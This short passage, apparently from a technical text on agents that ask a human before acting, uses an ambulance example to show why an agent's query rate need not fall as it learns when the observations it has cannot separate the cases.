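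The query rate need not fall as the agent learns. Suppose the agent meets 20,000 large white vehicles in a million steps, a tenth of them ambulances, and that neither driving on nor pulling over is acceptable for both ambulances and the other vehicles. Whenever the agent acts without asking, it has at least a 10 per cent chance of acting unacceptably, because nothing it has observed distinguishes the ambulances from the others. To keep the expected number of unacceptable actions to one, it can skip at most 10 queries and must make the other 19,990. Twice as many steps require about twice as many queries, so the query rate stays near 2 per cent of steps.

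This limit would disappear if the agent had a siren detector or an action that was acceptable beside both kinds of vehicle, because it could then learn what to do from a limited number of answers.
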